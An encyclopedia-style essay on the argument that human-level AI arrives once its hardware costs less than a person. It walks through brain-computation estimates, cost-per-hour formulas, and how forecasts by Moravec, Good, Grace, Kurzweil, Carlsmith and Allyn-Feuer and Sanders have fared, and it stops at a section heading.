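# The argument that human-level AI arrives when it costs less than a human being

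## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do mental work about as well as people can. Since the 1960s, some forecasters have tried to use its cost to predict when it will arrive. They estimate how much computing a human brain does, follow the falling price of computers, and look for the year in which that much computing will cost less than a human being. Until then, they reason, people will remain the cheaper way to do mental work, and hardly anyone will have a reason to build the machine.

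In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea a form that later writers still dispute. He estimated that the largest supercomputers of his day, which cost tens of millions of dollars each, were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power. He did not expect anyone to use them as artificial people, because millions of real people were available for far less. Artificial people, he wrote, would make "economic sense only when they cost less than humans".

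### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A human brain does a finite amount of computing (technical).
2. Engineers can get a machine that does as much computing to do a person's work (technical).
3. Computing keeps getting cheaper (technical in its causes, economic in what it measures, since a price includes the seller's profit).
4. A person has a price: somebody pays a definite amount for what a person does (economic).

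So at some date the machine costs less than the person, and somebody builds it. This last step also assumes that buyers choose by price and that no law, preference or shortage of machines stops them.

Forecasters state the first premise in FLOP, short for floating point operations. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. A count of FLOP measures an amount of computing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it is commonly used to measure the computing that goes into making a model. FLOP/s, the number of these operations a machine does each second, measures speed. "Brain-equivalent computing" is the speed, in FLOP/s, that a forecaster judges enough to do what a human brain does.

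Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods of estimation and found figures from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. He did not claim that neurons perform floating point operations. His figures also assume that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough, which real computers often can't. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Because the brain is known to be highly efficient, the model then raises the yearly figure to 10^24 for the hardest tasks, with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 in either direction.

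For the bare conclusion any of these numbers will serve, since all of them are finite. For the date they matter a great deal.

Most of the doubt concerns the second premise. All of Carlsmith's figures assume the right software, which may be very hard to create. Moravec was optimistic because programs for computer vision, speech recognition and reading print had improved about as fast as the computers available to researchers. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (2015), Katja Grace, who wrote for the forecasting project AI Impacts, described two extremes. The brain may use easy algorithms, in which case the first people with enough hardware will succeed after trying a bit. Or it may have "big algorithmic secrets", in which case no affordable amount of hardware makes up for not knowing them. Grace placed most possibilities between the two.

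Evidence for the third premise goes back to 1940. By Moravec's count, the computing that a given sum could buy grew a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, or about 41% a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The similarity of the two rates proves little because they measure different things (Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on specification sheets and prices the chip without the server around it), but neither series shows a halt. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a much faster rate, with the cost of a given AI workload falling fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The same paper notes that the real fall may be smaller if much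 of the new computing goes to other uses, such as AI research. The date depends heavily on the rate, since a tenfold fall in cost takes nearly six years if performance per dollar grows 49% a year, and less than two if costs fall fourfold a year.

As for the fourth premise, people do not all cost the same, so machines would not enter the whole labour market on a single date. In a growth model that Robin Hanson published in 2001, machines take only the jobs where their advantage over people is greatest while they are expensive, and most of the others later. Wages may also change as machines get cheaper, which a forecast overlooks if it compares the cost of a future machine with today's wage. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy based on the first premise, in which the brain's finite capacity limits how much computing any task can need. Wages in that economy stay high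 as long as labour is scarce relative to capital. Once machines can do every task, the effective returns to labour and to capital become equal.

### From a purchase price to an hourly cost

A computer's price and a worker's wage can be compared only in the same unit, such as dollars per hour. In Grace's smallest example, a "brain" that costs $1,000, lasts a few years and does useful work for 40 hours a week costs 16 cents an hour. A machine that costs a hundred times as much can still be cheap by the hour if it runs continuously. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* converts a purchase price of about $100,000 into roughly $2 an hour over five years of continuous use.

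The capital cost is the price of the hardware and buildings, spread over their working life with interest. It includes interest because the owner either borrowed the money or gave up the chance to lend it.

The calculation also has to separate training from inference, and fixed cost from marginal cost. Training produces a model: a computer works through huge amounts of text, images or other data, and the model learns patterns from them. Inference is running the finished model to do work. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US commission on China wrote for Congress, describes training as often the part of building a model that takes the most computing. Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many copies run. The marginal cost is what each further hour of work adds, which is mainly electricity once the machine is installed.

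Training a program can take far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and needed about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. Training accounts for nearly all the computation if the program classifies one image, half if it classifies a billion, and about 1% if it classifies a hundred billion. Moravec saw the commercial significance of this early and called it "decoupling training from use". Every human being has to learn individually, but a large computer at the factory can train a program once, and every copy then starts out fully trained.

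All of this fits into one line:

c = (P × k) / h + w × e + T / N

- c is the cost of one hour of the machine's work, in dollars.
- P is the price of enough hardware to run one human-level system.
- k is the yearly capital charge, the share of P that the owner has to recover each year.
- h is the number of hours the machine works in a year.
- w is the power it draws, in kilowatts, cooling included.
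- e is the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity.
- T is what it cost to train the model.
- N is the total number of hours that all copies of the model work before a better one replaces it.

For a machine that lasts n years, at a yearly interest rate r, the capital charge is k = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). Without interest it is 1/n, or a third for a machine that lasts three years. At 10% interest, the three-year charge rises to 0.402.

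The formula measures machine time in human-equivalent hours. One such hour is however long the machine needs to do what a competent person does in an hour. If the machine needs two hours to do that work instead of one, c doubles.

To find the price threshold, the hardware price below which the machine is cheaper than the person, set c equal to the person's hourly cost H and solve for P:

P* = (h / k) × (H − w × e − T / N)

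The bracket is the human's hourly cost, H, minus the hourly cost of electricity and training. If those two together exceed H, the bracket is negative and the machine would lose money even if the hardware were free. With electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and labour at $50 an hour, electricity alone would make the bracket negative if the machine drew more than 500 kilowatts.

### A computer that replaces $50-an-hour labour

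Grace mentions in a footnote that a computer that lasts three years and replaces someone who works for around $50 an hour should be worth around $1 million. If electricity and training cost nothing and the computer works day and night, the formula gives about $1.3 million, which is 26,280 hours at $50 an hour.

| Hours worked per year | Interest rate | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 8,760 (day and night) | none | about $1,314,000 |
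| 8,760 (day and night) | 10% | about $1,089,000 |
| 2,080 (40 hours a week) | none | $312,000 |
| 2,080 (40 hours a week) | 10% | about $259,000 |

Accounting for interest lowers the threshold by about a sixth, while limiting the machine to office hours lowers it by more than three quarters. A forecaster who assumes that a machine will work all night is therefore also assuming that there is work for it to do all night, and that assumption affects the threshold much more than any disagreement over interest rates.

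In *Hardware Progress*, a message to a mailing list for builders of computer clusters, Brown (2002) quoted and answered a post whose unnamed writer reached $3 million by the same method. The writer multiplied five by five by $120,000, assuming that a computer works five times a person's productive hours, that the hardware has five years to pay for itself, and that a technical professional costs $120,000 a year. The writer put brain-equivalent computing at 10^14 FLOP/s and the price of that much hardware at $39.7 million, and expected the "economic crossover" within four years.

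Calculating such dates takes one more step. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) sets the threshold at $2.6 million, the cost of a human at $100 an hour over three years. It divides an estimate of the brain's speed by that sum to get H, the computing per dollar at which hardware matches a person. The wait in years is then log(H/C) / log(R), where C is the computing a dollar buys now and R is the factor by which that grows each year. Using the ends of its ranges, AI Impacts got dates from 14 years before the paper to 41 years after it. Ranges this wide are usual because the inputs are uncertain.

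Adding electricity back into the $50 example changes little if the machine's power use is modest. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts. A computer that drew a thousand times as much would use $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, which would lower the threshold by 4%.

The training cost per hour of work depends on how many copies of the model are running. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. If 100 copies run day and night for three years, training adds about $380 to the cost of each hour of work, more than seven times the wage. With 100,000 copies, it adds 38 cents. The argument is therefore much stronger for a machine that replaces a whole occupation than for one that replaces a single person, provided that hardware prices don't rise when somebody orders a hundred thousand machines.

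Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, applied this kind of calculation to a real chip, Nvidia's H100. They assumed a price of $30,000, another $30,000 for energy, and a working life of three years at 40% of full speed, which gave about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a brain-equivalent year costs about $15,000, or $1.70 an hour around the clock. At 10^16 FLOP/s, it costs ten times as much. Their energy figure is high, but they leave out interest and the cost of any hardware besides the chip. They acknowledge that they also leave out robot bodies and the effect of demand on the price of computing. The lower figure is what the hardware might cost for a system that used it as well as the brain does, and nobody had such a system when they wrote.

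### Three human prices and three views

So far the human side of the comparison has been a wage. Writers on the subject have used three different prices:

- the cost of raising a person, which is what it takes to bring a child up and educate it to working age;
- the wage, or more fully what an employer pays for an hour of somebody's work;
- the value of a statistical life, which economists get by taking what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death and scaling it up to one death avoided.

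The first and last are lump sums, so a forecaster can compare them directly with a purchase price, but a wage must first be converted as described above.

People who accept the arithmetic still disagree about what it predicts. Moravec and others hold that human-level AI arrives when the hardware becomes cheap enough, because computing power sets the pace and the software follows. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* gives this view modern support, claiming that hardware efficiency has been the binding constraint on AI models for 70 years. A more pessimistic camp holds that human-level AI will cost more than people for decades. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) tabulates hourly running costs for a range of computing needs and prices, and at 2023 prices a system that needs 10^20 FLOP/s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars an hour.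 Others deny that the price of hardware decides the date at all, for the reason Robert Brown, a physicist at Duke University, gave in his answer to the $3 million post. He argued that intelligence is still a problem of algorithms, and that existing computers might already be fast enough "if we only knew how".

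## The view that human-level AI arrives when the hardware becomes cheap enough

People who hold this view accept that human-level AI also requires software, but they expect researchers to write it fairly soon after getting computers powerful enough to experiment with. On this view, researchers will get those computers once they are cheap enough, so the price of hardware can be used to predict roughly when human-level AI will arrive, allowing for some lag. Forecasters in this camp disagree widely about how far the price has to fall.

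### A machine that would be "cheap at the price"

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good guessed that highly intelligent machines would arrive in 1978. He expected the cost to be high because the human cerebral cortex has some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that bring signals in). He admitted that he might have overestimated the cost, since electronic parts would run about a million times as fast as neurons, but he thought the machine would be "cheap at the price" either way.

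Good expected the money to buy much more than one artificial worker. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby to cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more. Its owners could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. He expected science to develop explosively after that, with major advances in medicine every month.

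In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. He was in effect comparing the cost of the machine with the cost of raising a person. Good (1966) conceded that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought that twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one, meaning a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He replied that Bowden had overlooked the "intelligence explosion" that would follow once such a machine designed better machines. By then Good had become more cautious about the date, calling it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would come within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

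If Good was right, the most a buyer would pay for the first machine does not depend on human wages. A buyer who believed him would pay up to the value of a scientific explosion, as soon as engineers could build the machine.

### An offer easily refused

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, estimated what the hardware for human-level AI would have cost at the time. The PDP-10, a computer that many AI researchers used, carried out a million instructions a second. Moravec counted 40 billion neurons in the brain, each able to switch a thousand times a second, and concluded that a program that thinks like a human would need about a million PDP-10s. A scientific computer that did the work of a hundred PDP-10s cost $10 million. Ten thousand of these would be enough, but they would cost $100 billion, which Moravec called "an offer easily refused".

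The cost of computing had been falling by a factor of ten every five years, and at that rate what cost $100 billion would cost $10 million twenty years later. Engineers could cut the cost by up to another factor of a thousand, to as little as $10,000, by building special circuits for the job instead of running programs on a general-purpose computer. So he forecast that human-equivalent machines would cost a year's salary by about 1998.

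Moravec relied on evolution to argue that the software could be found. Octopuses, birds and mammals became intelligent separately, from unintelligent ancestors, so he reasoned that intelligence needs no improbable leaps. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Technology had reached electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980, so he forecast truly smart machines after another thirty years, by 2010. The forecast is weak because he chose the milestones himself, but the argument that the software can be found is stronger, and he kept using it.

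### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Twenty years later, by Moravec's own account, AI programs were barely a match for insects. He blamed AI laboratories' budgets. He measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions a second. In the 1960s a machine with a good fraction of 1 MIPS cost a few million dollars. The price of 1 MIPS was $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the middle of the decade, and $1,000 in 1990, when it was the price of a cheap personal computer. AI laboratories had less money and more researchers, so as prices fell they bought more computers but hardly any faster ones. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Once prices could fall no further, speeds began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs that read text and recognised speech appeared in the same years.

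Moravec compared the rest of AI research with computer chess, which improved steadily during the years when the rest of the field was stuck. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Moravec attributed this progress to a handful of good ideas and especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

The comparison is good evidence about chess, though Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that many AI researchers had chosen fields where they thought knowledge was scarce and computing power was not. Moravec partly conceded the point, replying that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given 100 trillion operations a second overnight. He still thought that, under the conditions of 1998, computing power determined the pace of progress.

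### From the retina to the brain

Moravec estimated how much computing AI would need by starting from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand fairly well what the retina does, and programmers had written robot vision software that does a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, a machine needs 100 million MIPS to match the whole brain.

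Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS is a hundred times his 1978 estimate of a million PDP-10s, or a million MIPS. It is still far too little to simulate a brain cell by cell, because it allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, and a real neuron can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second. Moravec had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does as a whole, without simulating each neuron.

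Moravec checked his figure for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would make the two players evenly matched, as the result suggested. But he had no separate evidence for that efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible if Deep Blue had won with a tenth of the computing power.

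The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain. Anders Sandberg, who later wrote a study of brain emulation, pointed out in the commentary that the retina is highly optimised and fairly uniform, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons. Scaling by neurons rather than volume would lower Moravec's figure by one or two orders of magnitude. However, Sandberg's own rough count of signals between columns of cells in the cortex gave 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that volume is the better guide, because one neuron with ten thousand connections may do the work of fifty small ones. He also allowed that his estimate could be wrong in either direction, since evolution may have packed more or less computing into the retina than into other tissue.

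A hundredfold error in estimating the brain's computing power matters less if computer prices fall fast. In the late 1990s computer performance seemed to be doubling every year, and at that pace such an error shifts the predicted date by less than seven years. Moravec's method can therefore work with a poor estimate of the brain, as long as prices keep falling fast.

### Why nobody would pay early

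Moravec saw no reason to spend a "rare twenty-million-dollar asset" on imitating one person while physicists needed such machines for calculations that nothing else could do. In his view, AI would have to wait until a machine's "brain" cost about $1,000, and the trend he plotted showed that $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

David Villa, another commentator, thought that $20 million would be money well spent. He wrote that physicists spend far more to test one theory against another, and that if spending $20 million came close to producing human intelligence, spending $30 million or $40 million might surpass it and lead to very cheap, very powerful minds. His argument is close to Good's reply to Bowden.

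Moravec answered that the bill would be hundreds of millions at least, and that too few people believed it would pay off. Enough people had believed this in the 1960s that projects for automatic translation and for managing a nuclear war drew funding on a national scale, but computers then fell so far short of the brain that even this money couldn't make up the difference. He also argued that computing power grows only in proportion to the money spent, but exponentially with time. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a budget ten times as large brings the date forward by only log2(10), or about 3.3, years. He preferred to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

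Moravec made up a small model to show the trade-off. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. In year 1 the workstation runs at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. A field of 1,000 researchers, each with a workstation, therefore costs $200 million a year. In the model, Moravec then dismissed some of the researchers and divided the computing among the rest.

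| Researchers | Yearly cost of each one's computer | Year in which AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

Using computers a hundred times as expensive brings human-level AI six years sooner. Moravec divided up only the hardware budget, but spending the saved salaries on computers too would gain at most about one more year. Few people could use the ten researchers' AI, because in year 14 it would still cost $10 million a year to run, and few applications are worth that much. The public would have to wait several more years for the price to come down.

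Moravec doubted that ten people could develop human-level AI at all. He thought of AI research as trial and error, in which many discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson noted that Moravec's model leaves out how many trials the work needs and how the number of trials varies with the number of researchers. The model can therefore be used to estimate when the hardware would be ready under each budget, but not whether anybody would have the program.

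The model's price threshold also differs from that of the paper it is used to defend. Moravec gave the researcher and the workstation the same yearly cost, so in the first row AI arrives when running it costs as much as employing a researcher. The threshold is therefore a professional salary, as it was in 1978, and far above $1,000.

### $1,000 or $1 million

Grace saw no reason for anyone to wait until a human-level "brain" cost $1,000. At that price it could earn at least several hundred times its hourly cost, so she thought someone would surely have bought one much earlier. She allowed that labour has costs besides the brain, but did not think they were enough to explain the difference. She expected somebody to build a human-level machine by the time it cost about $1 million, her figure for a computer that replaces $50-an-hour labour.

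Grace's threshold of $1 million is a thousand times Moravec's threshold of $1,000. She estimated that the price of computing fell tenfold about every four years, so hardware would reach her threshold about twelve years before his, however much computing power the brain turns out to need. She converted Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and put the price of hardware in 2015 at about $3 per billion FLOP/s. A machine that powerful then cost about $90,000. At her rate of decline, the price would have fallen to $1 million in about 2011 and would reach $1,000 in about 2023.

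She then calculated the hourly cost of matching other estimates of the brain's computing power, at 10^-13 dollars for an hour of one FLOP/s. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had written in *The Singularity Is Near* that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to functionally reproduce human intelligence. In 2008, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at three levels of detail: the firing of neurons, the electrical behaviour inside them, and their chemistry.

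| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year it falls to $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | about 2009 (already past) |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behaviour | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The costs differ by a factor of more than 300 billion, but the dates differ by less than fifty years. This reassures forecasters who trust the price trend, because the hardware becomes affordable within a lifetime even on the highest estimate of what the brain requires. It also means that the forecast depends almost entirely on the trend. Sandberg and Bostrom had forecast when $1 million would buy enough hardware, and got 2019 to 2044 from the trend in supercomputers but 2042 to 2087 from the trend in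 ordinary computers.

Grace concluded from the table that human-level AI is more likely than usual during the years when hardware might be reaching human level, and she thought the world had already entered those years. If they passed without human-level AI, forecasters could at least rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important.

### How the hardware forecasts fared

By its own measure, Moravec's 1978 forecast was fairly accurate for expensive computers. He expected $10 million to buy the power of a million PDP-10s by the turn of the century, and in 1998 computers costing tens of millions of dollars ran at a few million MIPS. But the machine he expected for a year's salary did not appear. AI programs in 1998 each had about 500 MIPS, a two-thousandth of what he had called for in 1978.

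Moravec's later forecast, 100 million MIPS for $1,000 in the 2020s, has probably come true. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for Nvidia's H100 in 2023 imply that a $30,000 chip averages about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 40% of full speed, or about 4 × 10^13 for each $1,000. That is slightly more than Grace's conversion of Moravec's figure. The comparison is generous because it leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer and counts the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI work. Grace's conversion also relies on a relationship that held for older and quite different machines.

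Still, the result is striking for a forecast made a quarter of a century earlier, especially because Moravec himself had lost confidence in it. In 2009 he thought that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that home computers, then at about 10,000 MIPS, would need another 20 or 30 years. He was looking at ordinary processors. *Early retirement*, a Foresight Institute blog post that discusses his and Kurzweil's dates, bases its estimate on graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once. At $2,500 for a trillion operations a second, it estimates that a brain-level machine would cost between $25,000 and $250,000, "in the range of cars to houses".

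Kurzweil's hardware forecast looks almost the same as Moravec's, but it failed. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by around 2020. He estimated that this would take 10^16 operations a second, and by the same H100 arithmetic, $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of that in 2023. If performance per dollar keeps growing at the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for AI chips, $1,000 will buy the full amount in about 2037. The two men disagreed little about computers, but their estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of about 300, which was enough to make Moravec's forecast right and Kurzweil's nearly two decades early.

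Grace's price projection was close. At a tenfold fall every four years, the price of 10^16 FLOP/s should have dropped from $1,000 an hour in 2015 to $10 in 2023. It was about $17 by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, though part of that fall comes from the move to lower precision. Her next date, 2027 for 10^18 FLOP/s at $100 an hour, looks too early. By the same figures, that much computing power was about $1,700 an hour in 2023, and at Epoch AI's slower rate of decline it would reach $100 around 2030.

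### How the forecasts of AI fared

No intelligent machine had appeared by Good's date of 1978, or by the end of the century. The truly smart machines that Moravec predicted did not arrive by 2010. He later promised robots for that year that would be as big as people and have roughly the abilities of a lizard, but these did not arrive either. They were supposed to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage.

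Several of the predicted dates had not yet passed by October 2026. Kurzweil expected programmers to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029, which the Foresight Institute post took as an upper bound. The post also predicted that by 2030 most AIs would be more intelligent than most people, and a lot cheaper. Moravec gave a date of around 2020 in the commentary and 2040 in a popular article. In the paper itself, he compared human skills to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. The water had covered arithmetic long ago and had reached the foothills of chess and theorem-proving. He expected it to cover the peaks of locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction within another half century, so by the late 2040s. By October 2026, AI systems could match human specialists at many kinds of mental work, but people still disputed whether any of them was human-level.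 Physical skills remained harder for machines than theorem-proving, which is roughly the order Moravec predicted.

One version of the view has already failed. It assumed that Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, that $1 million was cheap enough, and that software would follow quickly. Human-level AI should then have appeared in the early 2010s, so at least one of these assumptions was wrong. Grace remarked in 2015 that on these assumptions the robot revolution would already have begun.

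Moravec's own threshold of $1,000 moves the date to about 2023, and a defender could point out that AI improved very quickly around then. But choosing the threshold after seeing that progress would be a poor test. The progress doesn't weaken Grace's reasons for rejecting $1,000, and Kurzweil's or Sandberg and Bostrom's figures would fit the same years with a higher threshold. A higher price can always offset a higher brain estimate, so a single date cannot confirm either.

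Moravec also wrongly expected the money to come from mass-market robots, and he did not expect anyone to tie up a $20 million computer to imitate a person. In the 2020s companies trained language models on computers that cost far more than that, well before those models could do everything a person can. They could afford to because they sold the use of each model to millions of customers, relying on the separation of training from use that Moravec himself had described. He compared the cost of one machine with the cost of one person, which is the wrong comparison for a developer. A developer can build a human-level system while each copy still costs more to run than a person, if it expects the running cost to fall or has customers with unusually valuable work. Such systems would then become common when they reach the price threshold, but the first may come years earlier, as it does for the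 ten researchers in Moravec's model.

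## The view that human-level AI will cost more than people for decades

Moravec and Grace disagreed about how cheap the hardware had to be, but if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is right, it was cheap enough to meet either standard by the mid-2020s. More pessimistic forecasters use the same calculation, but they think the brain does far more computing than Moravec supposed and that computer prices will fall more slowly than they used to. By their estimates, a machine that can do a person's work will cost many times a person's wage until mid-century or later.

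### Ten steps to $25 an hour

The fullest statement of this view is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote in 2023 for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a common name for human-level AI. The contest defined it roughly as AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to be $25 an hour. A machine that outthought everyone but cost $1,000 an hour would not qualify, nor would a cheap one that could do only some jobs well. The definition includes physical work, so the machine would also need a body.

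They divided the outcome into ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming all the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% |
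| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to about 1.1%, and the five possible derailments reduce that to 0.4%.

The second step is less obvious than the others, since computers can already read text far faster than people can. Sanders explained in an online discussion that the slow part of learning is gathering data in the real world, not the training run. To learn a job, a system has to try it, gather data, train on the data and then go back with a better plan for gathering more. Faster chips don't shorten the wait for real-world results in each round.

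Two of the ten steps matter only because the forecast sets such a high bar. The first human-level system for mental work would not need robots or enough chips to replace the whole workforce. The probabilities of the other eight steps multiply to about 1.4%, or 9% if the cost step were certain. Cost is therefore the largest single obstacle in the forecast, but the other steps would keep the odds low even if computing were free.

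### From one neuron to $2.5 million an hour

To estimate the running cost, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started with how much computing a brain does. They disagreed with the usual calculation, which treats a neuron as a simple device that does a little arithmetic when a signal arrives. They judged a real neuron to be about 1,000 times as complex as that model and to compute about 100 times as often as it fires, since a neuron that stays silent has still processed the signals reaching it.

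Together the two corrections multiply the estimate of the brain's computing power by 100,000. The result is 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which implies a starting estimate of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

They used a price of $2.50 an hour for 10^15 useful FLOP/s, meaning the speed a chip sustains in practice, which is rarely as high as the speed on its specification sheet. Their price is close to the $1.70 an hour that follows from Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the H100, so the two pairs of writers hardly disagree about what computing cost in 2023. At $2.50, a machine running at 10^20 FLOP/s costs $250,000 an hour, and one running at 10^21 costs $2.5 million.

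The higher figure is 100,000 times the target of $25, or five orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected better hardware to cut the cost by one or two orders of magnitude by 2043. Software would have to provide the other three or four by doing a person's work with a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the computing they attributed to the brain.

By the same numbers, $25 an hour bought 10^16 useful FLOP/s in 2023. If hardware becomes 10 to 100 times cheaper by 2043, $25 an hour will buy 10^17 to 10^18 useful FLOP/s. So the 16% is roughly the chance that a program can do nearly all human work with that much computing power.

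Their hardware forecast is cautious. A tenfold improvement over twenty years means growth of 12% a year, and a hundredfold improvement means 26%. Epoch AI measured 49% a year for AI chips from 2023 to 2025. If that rate held for twenty years, prices would fall by about three and a half orders of magnitude, and the machine would cost between $86 and $860 an hour in 2043. That would still miss the target, though not by much at the lower end. Three years of data can't justify a twenty-year extrapolation, and chipmakers may well find further gains harder. Even someone who rejects their hardware forecast could share their conclusion if their claims about the brain are right.

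### What Carlsmith's report supports

Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain was 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain, and he was more than 90% sure that 10^21 would be enough. The paper gives those last two figures as his range, which puts its own estimate at the top of the range instead of above it.

He got that range mainly by counting signals. Neurons communicate by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which pass to other neurons across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith put the number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15 and the average rate at 0.1 to 1 spike a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. He allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP for each crossing:

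- low end: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes a second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- high end: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike a second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith thought 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would also cover the processes that determine when neurons fire and the changes in the brain as it learns. He argued that the brain's other signalling processes, such as slow chemical messengers, would not add much.

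Carlsmith had three other methods. One was to scale up from a part of the brain, as Moravec did, but using the visual cortex as well as the retina. He treated the results as weak evidence. Another, which he discussed only briefly, was based on how much information moves around inside the brain.

The remaining method uses physics to set a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on the temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. This limit is a problem for the claim that a brain literally performs 10^21 FLOP/s. Adding two 16-bit numbers and keeping only a 16-bit answer erases about 16 bits, so 10^21 such additions a second would require about twice the maximum rate of erasure, even if the brain wasted no energy. The brain is also far less efficient than that.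 Carlsmith reports that a typical spike in the cortex uses 10 billion to 100 billion times the basic unit of heat energy in Landauer's formula.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could answer that the ceiling applies to the brain, while their estimate is for a computer, which may need many operations to imitate what a neuron does in one physical step. That is true, but their number is then an estimate of how much computation it takes to imitate neurons closely, and somebody building an AI may not need to imitate them at all.

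### Copying a brain or understanding it

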